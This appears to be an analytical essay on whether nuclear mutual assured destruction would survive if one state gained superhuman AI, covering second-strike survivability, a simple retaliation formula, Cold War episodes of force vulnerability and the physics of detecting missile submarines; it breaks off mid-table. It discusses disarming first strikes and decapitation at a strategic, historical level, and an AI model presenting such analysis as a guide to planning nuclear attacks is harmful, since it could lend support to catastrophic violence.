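# Whether Nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction Would Survive Among States with Superhuman AI

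## What makes nuclear retaliation certain enough to deter

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that could take this ability away from a rival in one blow would have much less reason to hold back, and the rival would have few good ways to resist it. Superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, including weapons research, might help a state do this. It could help the state find submarines and mobile missiles, intercept missiles in flight, or attack an enemy's nuclear command with cyber weapons.

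In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology director, argued that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a state far ahead in AI cannot simply impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival. If AI undermines deterrence, they said, the leading state could coerce its rivals with little to check it.

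A second strike deters because it changes what a would-be attacker stands to lose. Kenneth Waltz, a prominent theorist of nuclear deterrence, contrasted this with conventional war. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that a series of unlikely events would go its way. States take such gambles when they expect any defeat to be distant and the damage bearable. A nuclear attacker must consider that it could lose cities within hours. Errors in its estimates also matter less, because a leader who is wondering whether the country will lose two cities or ten is already looking for a way out of the war.

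Contests between nuclear powers depend more on resolve than on strength. Winter-Levy notes that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. In a memo during the 1961 Berlin crisis, the economist Thomas Schelling similarly advised President Kennedy to plan for a war of nerve and bargaining, in which destroying the target matters less than the message. Francis Gavin describes the memo in his introduction to the *Book Review Roundtable* on Robert Jervis's work. Deterrence does not stop all fighting, however. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear missions, and both governments worked to keep the conflict below the nuclear level.

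### A condition, whatever the policy

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, calls MAD a doctrine, as many writers do, which suggests that governments chose it. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command, doubted that the military had ever espoused such a doctrine, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. A force built only for MAD needs enough warheads left after a surprise attack to destroy the enemy's cities and industry, and American officers wanted more flexible plans. Many of these plans were for counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities.

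Two states can therefore be in a condition of MAD while both plan, spend and train to get out of it. Milne (2017), in a Princeton dissertation on nuclear rivals, distinguishes the situation of mutual vulnerability from the decision to accept it, which is one of a state's long-term options. This distinction matters for AI because MAD depends on what each side's forces can do, so a change in technology could end it without any government deciding to end it, and perhaps without the weaker side noticing. The extreme case is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate in any way that matters.

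### How nuclear forces survive an attack

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press sort the methods of protecting retaliatory forces from a first strike into hardening, concealment and redundancy. They think it is getting harder for these forces to survive.

Silos, the main example of hardening, are reinforced underground shafts that each hold one missile. Because silos do not move, an attacker can locate them in peacetime, so a missile's safety depends on the strength of its silo and the inaccuracy of the incoming warhead. Mobile launchers, the heavy vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, rely on concealment. They drive between hiding places, under netting or in tunnels, and an attacker must find them deep inside enemy territory. Ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) hide in a much larger space and can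 stay submerged for months. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they must leave their bases before the warheads land.

Redundancy means having many weapons of several kinds. An attacker facing missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines has to solve three different problems in the same hour, and destroying two of these forces may achieve little if the attack on the third fails.

The nine nuclear-armed states mix these methods in very different proportions. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

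| State | Stockpiled warheads | Of these, deployed | Ballistic missile submarines | Other main forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400 silo missiles, about 65 nuclear-capable bombers |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 324 intercontinental missiles in silos and on mobile launchers, about 60 bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 | 775 land-based launchers, 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | 50 aircraft |
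| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 | None |
| India | 190 | 12 | 4 launched, perhaps 3 operational | 88 land-based launchers, 48 aircraft |
| Pakistan | 170 | None | None | 126 land-based launchers, 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | None | None (5 other submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles) | 50 land-based missiles, about 50 aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | None | None operational | Land-based missiles of short to intercontinental range |

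*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda.*

A breakthrough in finding submarines would hurt some of these states far more than others. The United States has about 970 warheads deployed at sea, 400 in silos and 300 at bomber bases, so submarines carry close to 60 percent of its deployed strategic force. In Russia the share is about 40 percent, and land-based missiles carry more. France assigns 240 of its 290 warheads to submarines, and Britain assigns all of its warheads to them. China assigns 72 of its 620 warheads to submarines. Better tracking of mobile launchers, which Russia also uses, would weaken China's deterrent more. According to Winter-Levy, the United States never adopted mobile launchers because the public would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around the country.

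The total number of submarines also overstates how many are hidden at sea at any moment. Two of the 14 American boats are usually in long-term maintenance, and one or two more may be in shorter repairs. Britain always keeps at least one of its four boats on patrol, carrying about 40 warheads.

Silo missiles can also survive an attack if they are fired after it is detected and before it lands, which is called launch on warning. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades so that they can do this, and they hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide. The pressure to launch early comes partly from missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads, because a single such missile can threaten up to ten silos. China seems to be moving toward launch on warning too. Kristensen and Korda report a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese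 satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China has meanwhile reaffirmed its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and there is no public evidence that the missiles in its new silos carry nuclear warheads.

### Three routes to undoing a second strike

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a state could neutralise a rival's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal before launch, which requires pinpointing every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the nuclear command system, meaning the sensors, people and communication links that detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on the order. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate was no longer credible.

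An attacker could combine the three, and a simple formula shows how they add up:

warheads arriving = N × survival share × chance the order arrives × reliability × (1 − share intercepted)

Suppose a state has 1,000 usable warheads and a first strike destroys 90 percent of them. Suppose also that the order to retaliate has a 90 percent chance of getting through, 80 percent of the surviving warheads work, and missile defences stop half of the incoming warheads.

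| Term | What it measures | Value | Warheads left | How AI might move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Warheads available for use when the attack begins | 1,000 | 1,000 | Little in the short run, since new forces take years to build |
| Survival share | Fraction of N that the first strike fails to destroy | 0.10 | 100 | Down, through better detection and tracking; up, through better hiding and decoys |
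| Chance the order arrives | Probability that surviving forces receive, or already hold, valid instructions to fire | 0.9 | 90 | Down, through cyber attack; up, through cyber defence |
| Reliability | Fraction of those weapons that launch, fly and detonate as designed | 0.8 | 72 | Probably little from outside; better maintenance could raise it |
| 1 − share intercepted | Fraction that gets past missile defences | 0.5 | 36 | Down, if defences learn to tell warheads from decoys; up, if attackers improve their decoys |

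In this example, an average of 36 warheads reach the attacker. Most Russian submarine warheads have a yield of about 100 kilotons, six or seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb, so even after an extraordinarily successful first strike, the attacker faces the loss of dozens of cities. If the strike destroys 99 percent of the arsenal, the average falls to 3.6. To get it below one, the attacker would also need to intercept about 90 percent of the incoming warheads.

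Because the terms multiply, moderate gains on every route can give an attacker a large overall gain without perfection on any of them. Halving the survival share, the chance that the order arrives and the fraction that gets past defences would cut 36 to 4.5. The most worrying feature of a general-purpose technology like AI is that it might improve submarine tracking, cyber operations and missile defence within the same few years.

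#### What each term depends on

For a surprise attack on an ordinary day, N is closer to the number of deployed warheads than to the stockpile. China has about 34 deployed warheads and a stockpile of about 620. In a crisis that lasted weeks, it could load many more. Its stockpile is also growing, although Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that even with more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. No state can raise N quickly. The new American silo missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years behind schedule, and the first of the new American submarines is about 17 months late.

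The order to retaliate can arrive even if the government that should give it has been destroyed. British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the system judged that the national leadership had been wiped out. Arrangements like these preserve some chance of retaliation, which a cyber attack on the capital's communications would not necessarily eliminate. AI already has some role in nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda describe the common assumption that it does support work, such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, and has no role in launch authority or targeting.

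Missile reliability gets less attention than it deserves. Britain has not had a successful Trident test launch in more than a decade, though test equipment attached to the missile caused the most recent failure, in 2024. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, has failed far more tests than it has passed. The reliability of 0.8 in the example may be too high for some weapons and too low for others, and outsiders can only guess at the true figures.

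#### Where the formula misleads

The formula wrongly treats its terms as independent. Launch on warning raises the share of silo missiles that survive, but only if the order arrives within minutes, so an attacker who delays the order by half an hour also destroys the missiles. Winter-Levy similarly thinks a cyber attack might give an attacker time to find submarines and mobile launchers.

Missile defence also works better against a small, uncoordinated response, which strategists call ragged retaliation, because a defence has a limited number of interceptors and a large salvo can overwhelm it. The defence's success therefore depends on the first strike's success, which can be ruinous for the attacker. In the example, the defence stops 36 of 72 working warheads. If the strike goes worse than planned and half the arsenal survives, the attacker faces 360 working warheads, and a defence that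 can stop 36 lets 324 through.

The figure of 36 is also an average, and nuclear weapons survive in batches. A loaded American submarine carries around 80 warheads on average, all of which are lost if it is sunk. An average of 36 could mean that a strike reliably leaves about that many warheads, or that there is a 90% chance of no retaliation and a 10% chance of retaliation with 360 warheads. Leaders might see those two prospects very differently, and how certain an attacker would have to be of avoiding retaliation is a separate question.

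### The dispute over how hard retaliation is to keep

Strategists disagree about how easily a state can keep the product of these terms high enough. Robert Jervis gave the fullest version of the optimistic answer in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He started from mutual second-strike capability, which he defined as a situation where neither side's first strike can eliminate the other's power to retaliate. According to Nina Tannenwald in Gavin's roundtable, Jervis thought military victory would then lose its meaning, because the loser could still destroy the winner's society. A state with a secure second strike would be safe even from an enemy with a much larger arsenal. Crises should be rare, and their outcomes should depend little on who has more weapons.

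On this view, the ability to destroy an enemy's cities is absolute and not relative, as Jervis put it in a passage quoted in Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*. Once enough warheads arrive, a larger N in the formula adds nothing. Waltz added that "enough" is not very hard to reach. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he argued that small nuclear forces are easy to hide and move, and that comparisons of force size are irrelevant if no disarming attack is possible. His own essay in The National Interest, *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, argues that the United States has far more warheads than deterrence requires and can cut them, but would obviously refuse to go below what it needs for a second strike.

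Past crises provide some evidence for this position. The Air University article revisits statistical models by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann and finds little sign that the nuclear balance affected who prevailed in crises or whether threats worked. Preble and Ruiz (2026) make the case again in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, against theorists who want the United States to seek a numerical or technological lead in nuclear weapons. But crises between states that could all retaliate cannot show what would happen if one of them lost that ability. A state with a working disarming strike would have a different kind of advantage from the superiority these studies examine.

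The usual objection to Jervis is that governments have not behaved as they should under his theory. They have pursued missile defence and counterforce, and George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. SIPRI (2026) finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power, after decades of efforts to rely on them less. Jervis's answer was that officials kept applying pre-nuclear habits of thought to a world where those habits no longer made sense. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues instead that the Cold War balance was more delicate than the theory implies, and that competing for advantage was therefore reasonable. The behaviour fits both explanations, so it cannot show which is right, but knowing how vulnerable the forces actually are would help.

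Lieber and Press argue in their Belfer Center brief that whether nuclear forces can survive an attack depends on the state of technology, which has increasingly favored the attacker. They calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. Better sensors also threaten forces that rely on hiding, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets to hit. They conclude that no delivery system is inherently secure, noting that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet ballistic missile submarine.

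The argument dates back to at least 1959, when Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was possible but not assured, and that a state would have it only through sustained effort. He thought counting weapons was a poor way to judge deterrence, since one outdated atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that the age of MAD was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that the warning came again 17 years later. The absence of a disarming strike over two decades of such warnings suggests some caution about how fast deterrence is eroding, but it does not refute them, since a state could have the capability without using it.

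The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Lieber and Press accept that states can still deploy nuclear forces in ways that protect them, and Jervis's conclusions hold only where both sides have a secure second strike. They disagree about how much a secure second strike costs to maintain and which states can afford it. The 90 percent figure is strong evidence about silos, whose positions an attacker knows, but has little bearing on submarines. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with Lieber and Press that the survival of nuclear forces is a contest of move and countermove, but they expect defenders to keep up in most cases, partly because many countermeasures are cheap. They are less sure about a sudden jump in AI capability that leaves rivals no time to respond.

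Lieber and Press expect a widening gap between strong nuclear powers, which can protect their own forces while threatening others, and weak ones, which will struggle to protect theirs. On present numbers, Russia and the United States are better placed than Britain, which may have a single submarine at sea, or Pakistan, which has no nuclear forces at sea and stores its warheads apart from their launchers.

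## Cold War periods when retaliatory forces looked vulnerable

In at least five periods between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s, officials in Washington or Moscow had reason to fear that a first strike could cripple their retaliatory forces. The United States was the vulnerable side in two of these periods and the Soviet Union in three. No attack followed, but both governments responded with expensive and sometimes dangerous changes to their forces.

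### American bombers on the ground

The American deterrent of the 1950s consisted mostly of bombers parked at a few dozen airfields. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND studied these bases early in the decade and concluded that a surprise attack by a fairly small Soviet force could destroy many of the bombers before they took off. Wohlstetter made the argument more generally in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", which he wrote for RAND in 1958 and published more widely in 1959.

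Much of the essay corrects mistaken figures. Wohlstetter wrote that the columnist Joseph Alsop had overstated the number of American bomber bases in the NATO countries more than tenfold when he claimed an attacker would need to hit 400 almost at once. Wohlstetter also calculated that if an enemy had 10,000 missiles, each of ten bombers would have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even with its own site and an extremely strong shelter. The journalist Richard Rovere had thought ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter such an enemy. American bombers averaged 31 hours of flying a month, about 4 percent of the time, and some flew without bombs, though many people believed that a third of them were always in the air and ready for combat.

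Wohlstetter wrote that a retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker could study all six, aim at the weakest and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter therefore rejected the popular argument that uncertainty protects the defender. An attacker has a better idea than the defender of how many missiles the attacker has and how accurate they are, and the defender's ignorance does not deter the attacker.

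American officials already shared some of these worries. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body under the National Security Council, estimated each year what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces summaries of its reports. In 1957 the subcommittee called for dispersed forces on constant alert, hardened missile sites and better warning systems. By 1960 the Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and the Navy had sent its first ballistic missile submarine on patrol. The Air Force also began flying some armed bombers around the clock. Wohlstetter had warned that this would increase the risk of accidents. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material, and the flights ended soon after the second.

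The United States could also avoid losing vulnerable bombers on the ground by striking first. In a 1958 briefing to the subcommittee, an Air Force officer, Brian Gunderson, noted that US policy rejected preventive war but argued that the country did not have to suffer a devastating surprise attack before launching its bombers. American war plans included an option to strike pre-emptively if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming. A mistaken warning could therefore have led the United States to start a nuclear war.

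The Soviet bomber threat turned out to be smaller than Washington had feared. A 1954 government study described a hypothetical attack in 1957 by about 1,000 Soviet long-range bombers on one-way missions. At the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers. Wohlstetter's point that the bases were vulnerable still held, because an attacker did not need hundreds of aircraft to destroy a few dozen airfields.

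### The small first strike of 1961

Within months of John F. Kennedy's inauguration, his advisers concluded that the United States led the Soviet Union in missiles, although he had campaigned on a supposed Soviet lead. In the summer of 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening Western access to West Berlin, where the few thousand Western troops could not have held out for long. If fighting broke out and went badly, the standing American war plan offered little except a massive attack on the Soviet Union, its allies and China with as many as 3,400 nuclear weapons.

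In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, sketched a smaller attack than the standing plan called for. He assumed that 88 aim points covered the main nuclear threat to the United States: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases, and 16 points at no more than eight missile sites. About 55 American bombers might be enough for the first wave, even if a quarter of them failed to arrive. Kaysen thought this wave would probably kill between 500,000 and 1,000,000 Soviet citizens. Under the standing plan, an attack with the full force would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population.

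Kaysen was much less sure how many Americans would die. He put the capacity of the whole Soviet force at 1,000 to 2,000 megatons. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people, because so many lived in New York and Chicago. To keep American deaths below that range, the strike and the air defences together would have had to stop more than 99 percent of Soviet explosive power. Kaysen acknowledged that there might be missile sites he had not counted, bombers already in the air, and missile submarines at sea. He hoped that a large American reserve would persuade Khrushchev not to use his surviving weapons on American cities, but admitted this was speculation.

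Kennedy took an interest in the study. After his briefing on it, the military received questions about whether a limited first strike was feasible and what would happen after a false alarm, according to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001). General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, doubted intelligence estimates that the Soviets had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He advised striking first if general nuclear war became inevitable. Kennedy did not comment but asked how quickly the Soviets could launch. The answer was five to ten minutes for missiles on full alert and up to three hours for those on routine standby. In October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan and let Kaysen's proposal drop.

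The United States used its lead for bargaining instead. With Kennedy's approval, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric hinted in a speech that the United States knew how few missiles the Soviets had, and warned that a Soviet attack would be self-destructive. A year later, partly to make up for his shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

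The American advantage soon shrank. In 1962 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee still found that the United States would come out ahead in a war in 1965, whichever side struck first. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage in a war between 1964 and 1968, even if the United States launched first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

Later writers have disagreed about how serious the American planning was. In a 1994 article in The American Prospect, James Galbraith concluded from a brief record of a July 1961 meeting that the military had presented Kennedy with a plan for a first strike in 1963. The fuller documents at the National Security Archive show that the briefing analysed a Soviet surprise attack and the American response. Kaysen's study did propose a first strike, but in a 1986 interview for the television series *War and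 Peace in the Nuclear Age* he called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He said he had not been very confident in the plan and had never thought carrying it out was a good idea. Some of his White House colleagues had objected at the time. Kaysen conceded that making a plan can be a step towards using it, but thought that having only a plan for an enormous strike could make such a strike more likely.

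### Tracking Soviet submarines

Soviet ballistic missile submarines were vulnerable for much longer. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. A submarine's machinery and propeller make low-pitched sounds that can carry for hundreds of kilometres in deep water. Boats leaving the Soviet Arctic for the Atlantic also had to pass through the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American and allied forces could look for them. A quieter American attack submarine could then follow a Soviet boat undetected. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* followed one for 47 days.

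The short range of Soviet missiles made the problem worse. The Yankee-class submarines, which entered service in the late 1960s, carried missiles with a range of about 2,400 kilometres, so they had to cross the ocean to threaten most American cities. In *The Third Battle*, Cote (2000) calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American anti-submarine warfare. Lieber and Press found that the United States at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during this period.

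The Soviet navy's most important remedy was a longer-range missile. In the 1970s the navy introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. This let it keep its missile submarines in bastions, home waters where it could protect them. Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can defend such waters with attack submarines, surface ships, aircraft and mines. Quieter submarines came later. The Soviets learned how easily the Americans could track their boats partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling them secrets in the late 1960s. Cote calls the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity".

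Through much of the 1970s, US planners also wrongly expected Soviet attack submarines to enter the Atlantic in large numbers and sink shipping. In fact, one of their main jobs had become guarding Soviet missile submarines. Dismukes (2020), in *The Return of Great-Power Competition*, describes important failures in American strategic intelligence during the Cold War and says that heavy spending, better technology and good luck made up for them.

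In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the US Navy openly threatened to send attack submarines into the bastions to attack Soviet missile submarines throughout a war, including while the fighting was still conventional. According to Stefanick, the Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985, 57 of them in the Atlantic. CSBA's *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End?* credits peacetime American deployments near the bastions with leading the Soviets to keep their best attack submarines at home.

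The strategy could also have made a crisis harder to control. Missile submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port, and a critic interviewed in CIMSEC's *1980s Maritime Strategy Series* feared that the Navy would therefore press to rush submarines into the Barents Sea, north of Russia, as soon as a crisis began. He thought this might have caused an unnecessary war. It would also have put the Soviet second strike at risk before any American president had decided on a nuclear attack. The extent to which better sensors could restore the American advantage at sea depends on today's submarines and oceans.

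### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the US land-based missile force. The United States had 1,054 missile silos. The Soviet Union was deploying 308 SS-18s, very large missiles that could each carry up to ten warheads. If each carried ten, the Soviet Union could aim almost three warheads at every American silo using SS-18s alone. Critics of arms control called the coming period of danger the "window of vulnerability".

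The United States would still have had well over 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea, so the fear depended on an argument about what a president would do with them. Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official, argued that submarine missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and would be useful mainly against cities. Lieber and Press's low estimate for such missiles in 1985 supports him on this point. A president who attacked Soviet cities would invite the Soviets to use their remaining missiles against American ones. Nitze thought the president might therefore give in, and that Soviet leaders might take greater risks if they expected this. The argument is logically sound, but it requires a Soviet leader to bet the country's survival on an American president doing nothing after an attack whose fallout would have killed millions of people.

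To reduce this vulnerability, the Carter administration planned to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that Soviet planners would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying them. Local opposition was strong and the cost was very high, and President Reagan cancelled the scheme in 1981. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, which were no less vulnerable than before. The commission argued that critics should have considered the silos together with the bombers. Soviet submarine missiles could hit bomber bases within minutes, but land-based missiles would take about half an hour to reach the silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, the United States would have time to fire its missiles after the first explosions, and if they timed both to land together,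 the bombers would have time to escape.

Soviet records released after the Cold War weakened the case further. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined them in "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't" (2008). He found that Soviet missiles of the period were less accurate than American intelligence had believed and could not have destroyed most of the American silo force. Washington had debated for years how to fix a vulnerability that existed mainly in American estimates. One result was a new missile that looked threatening to Moscow.

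### The MX and Soviet fears of decapitation

In 1983 the Soviet Union had 1,398 intercontinental missiles, all in silos. The United States planned to deploy 100 MX missiles, each with ten accurate warheads. Those 1,000 warheads could have attacked 500 silos, about 36 percent of the total, with two aimed at each. With one aimed at each, they could have covered all of the roughly 800 Soviet missiles that carried several warheads, which held most of the Soviet warheads on land. The MX alone could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because hundreds of silos and the submarines would have remained. But the United States was also developing the Trident II, an accurate submarine missile that could attack the remaining silos. Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles.

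The MX also gave each side a reason to fire early. Each missile carried ten warheads and sat in a vulnerable silo, so the Soviet Union could hope to destroy ten warheads with one or two of its own. The United States would therefore be tempted to launch its MX missiles before they could be hit, and Soviet planners could reasonably see them as first-strike weapons.

Soviet leaders were at least as worried about their own survival. A strike that killed them before they could order retaliation, which strategists call decapitation, might have left thousands of missiles unused. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on attacking Soviet leaders and military command. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officials believed these could hit command posts around Moscow in under ten minutes, although Washington said Moscow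 was out of range. Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a coming Western attack since 1981, and in November 1983 a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer, alarmed parts of the Soviet military. Historians still disagree about how alarmed the leadership was.

The Soviet Union made it harder for an attacker to find its missiles or stop its order to retaliate. In 1985 it began deploying the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile, and it later put another type of missile on trains. It also relied on satellites for launch on warning. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused one of these satellites to report American missile launches, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm.

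The Soviet Perimeter system, which went on duty in 1985, allowed the Soviet Union to retaliate even after its leadership was dead. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by David Hoffman, describes how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the General Staff failed, the decision to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept people in the system.

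Perimeter had an advantage over launch on warning, because a leader who trusted it did not have to act on an uncertain alarm within minutes. But Moscow kept the system secret, and few people in the West knew about it until the 1990s. Although it could ensure retaliation, it could not deter American planners who did not know it existed. Such systems affect present-day crises in other ways, depending on what rivals know about them.

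### Whether the weaknesses mattered

Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that scholars have exaggerated how hard it is to find submarines and mobile missiles. They describe American successes in tracking both during and after the Cold War, and conclude that second-strike forces have been much more vulnerable than most analysts admit. Soviet behaviour somewhat supports this conclusion and Green's view that the Cold War balance was delicate. A government confident in its deterrent would have had less reason to use so much of its navy to guard missile submarines, or to build Perimeter.

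The evidence for actual vulnerability has limits, however. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to its frequent use of words like "likely" and "could have". He also notes that Long and Green explicitly disclaim stronger versions of their argument. Disarming the Soviet Union would also have required more than tracking its submarines. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016), who usually stress vulnerability, think that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could have disarmed the other because there were too many targets and missiles were not accurate enough. This is compatible with Long and Green's findings. Parts of the Soviet arsenal were probably in serious danger for years, but the arsenal as a whole could still have destroyed the United States.

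The opposing view is that these weaknesses mattered little because no leader came close to exploiting them. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in 1969 that any real political leader would recognise in advance that losing even one city to a hydrogen bomb would be a catastrophic blunder. The events of 1961 fit his view well. During the Berlin crisis that year, the United States had perhaps its best chance of a successful first strike since the Soviets had acquired nuclear weapons, but Kennedy chose to negotiate, and the first-strike plan's own author did not want to use it either.

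Still, this restraint does not show that an advantage would be harmless. Kaysen had written the plan for use after a lost battle over Berlin, a situation Kennedy never faced. Power's advice to strike first applied only if war was already inevitable, and American plans kept a pre-emptive option even after 1963. Leaders who would never start a nuclear war in peacetime might strike first if they believed the other side was about to. The weaker side's vulnerability could also cause a war even if the stronger side never decided to start one, as Khrushchev's gamble in Cuba and Petrov's false alarm both suggest. Long and Green argue persuasively that keeping retaliatory forces survivable took continuous effort, as does Bundy that a merely good chance of disarming an opponent was not enough to tempt American presidents.

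Neither view is much help in judging a race that moves faster than the Cold War did. The Soviet Union needed about two years to end the American advantage of 1961, largely by building more of the weapons it already had. It took several years to equip its submarines with missiles they could fire from home waters, and more than a decade to make the submarines quiet. It had this time partly because its other forces could still retaliate while one was weak. The United States came closest to threatening every part of the Soviet deterrent at once in the mid-1980s, when its submarines threatened the bastions, its more accurate missiles threatened the silos, and the Pershing II threatened command posts. Even then, the Soviet Union had several years to respond, because the United States announced many of its new weapons long before deploying them.

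An advantage that appeared within months, in several fields and in secret, would have no close Cold War precedent. The Soviet experience at sea is a partial warning, because the US Navy followed some Soviet missile submarines without their crews knowing. No Cold War leader turned down a disarming strike that was almost certain to work, because no adviser could credibly offer one after the Soviet arsenal's first few years. Kennedy's caution in 1961 was a response to a plan that could easily have led to millions of American deaths, so it is weak evidence of what a leader would do if the expected losses were close to zero.

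## Whether AI can detect ballistic missile submarines

Ballistic missile submarines survive by hiding, and AI could threaten them by improving sensors or by extracting more from the data that existing sensors collect. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (International Security, 2026), Sanchez examined the technologies that analysts most often say could expose these submarines. Only one, using AI to process passive sonar signals, improved detection, and the improvement was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. This conclusion rests partly on the physics of seawater, which AI cannot change, but also on a judgement about how fast engineering will advance, which superhuman AI could prove wrong.

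### Why sound is the main signal

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A typical radar signal fades within about a centimetre of the surface. Radar worked against the submarines of the Second World War because they spent much of their time on the surface. As CSBA explains, the contest between radar and submarines effectively ended once snorkels, and later nuclear reactors, let submarines stay under water. Light reaches further than radar. In clear ocean water, blue-green light loses about two-thirds of its strength every 25 metres, and it fades much faster near coasts. Low-pitched sound can cross an ocean because the sea absorbs so little of it, so SOSUS could hear distant Soviet submarines.

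Sound bends as it travels through the sea, however, because its speed depends on the water's temperature, salinity and pressure. A submarine may therefore be easy to hear at one distance and almost inaudible at a shorter one. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) argues that warming oceans will change how well submarines can hide.

### The passive sonar equation

Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener. Engineers estimate whether it will detect a submarine with a simple sum:

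signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

All the terms are in decibels, where adding 10 multiplies the power by ten and adding 3 roughly doubles it. At a signal excess of zero, the system has an even chance of detecting the submarine. The values below are illustrative.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source level | Strength of the submarine's sound one metre away | 120 |
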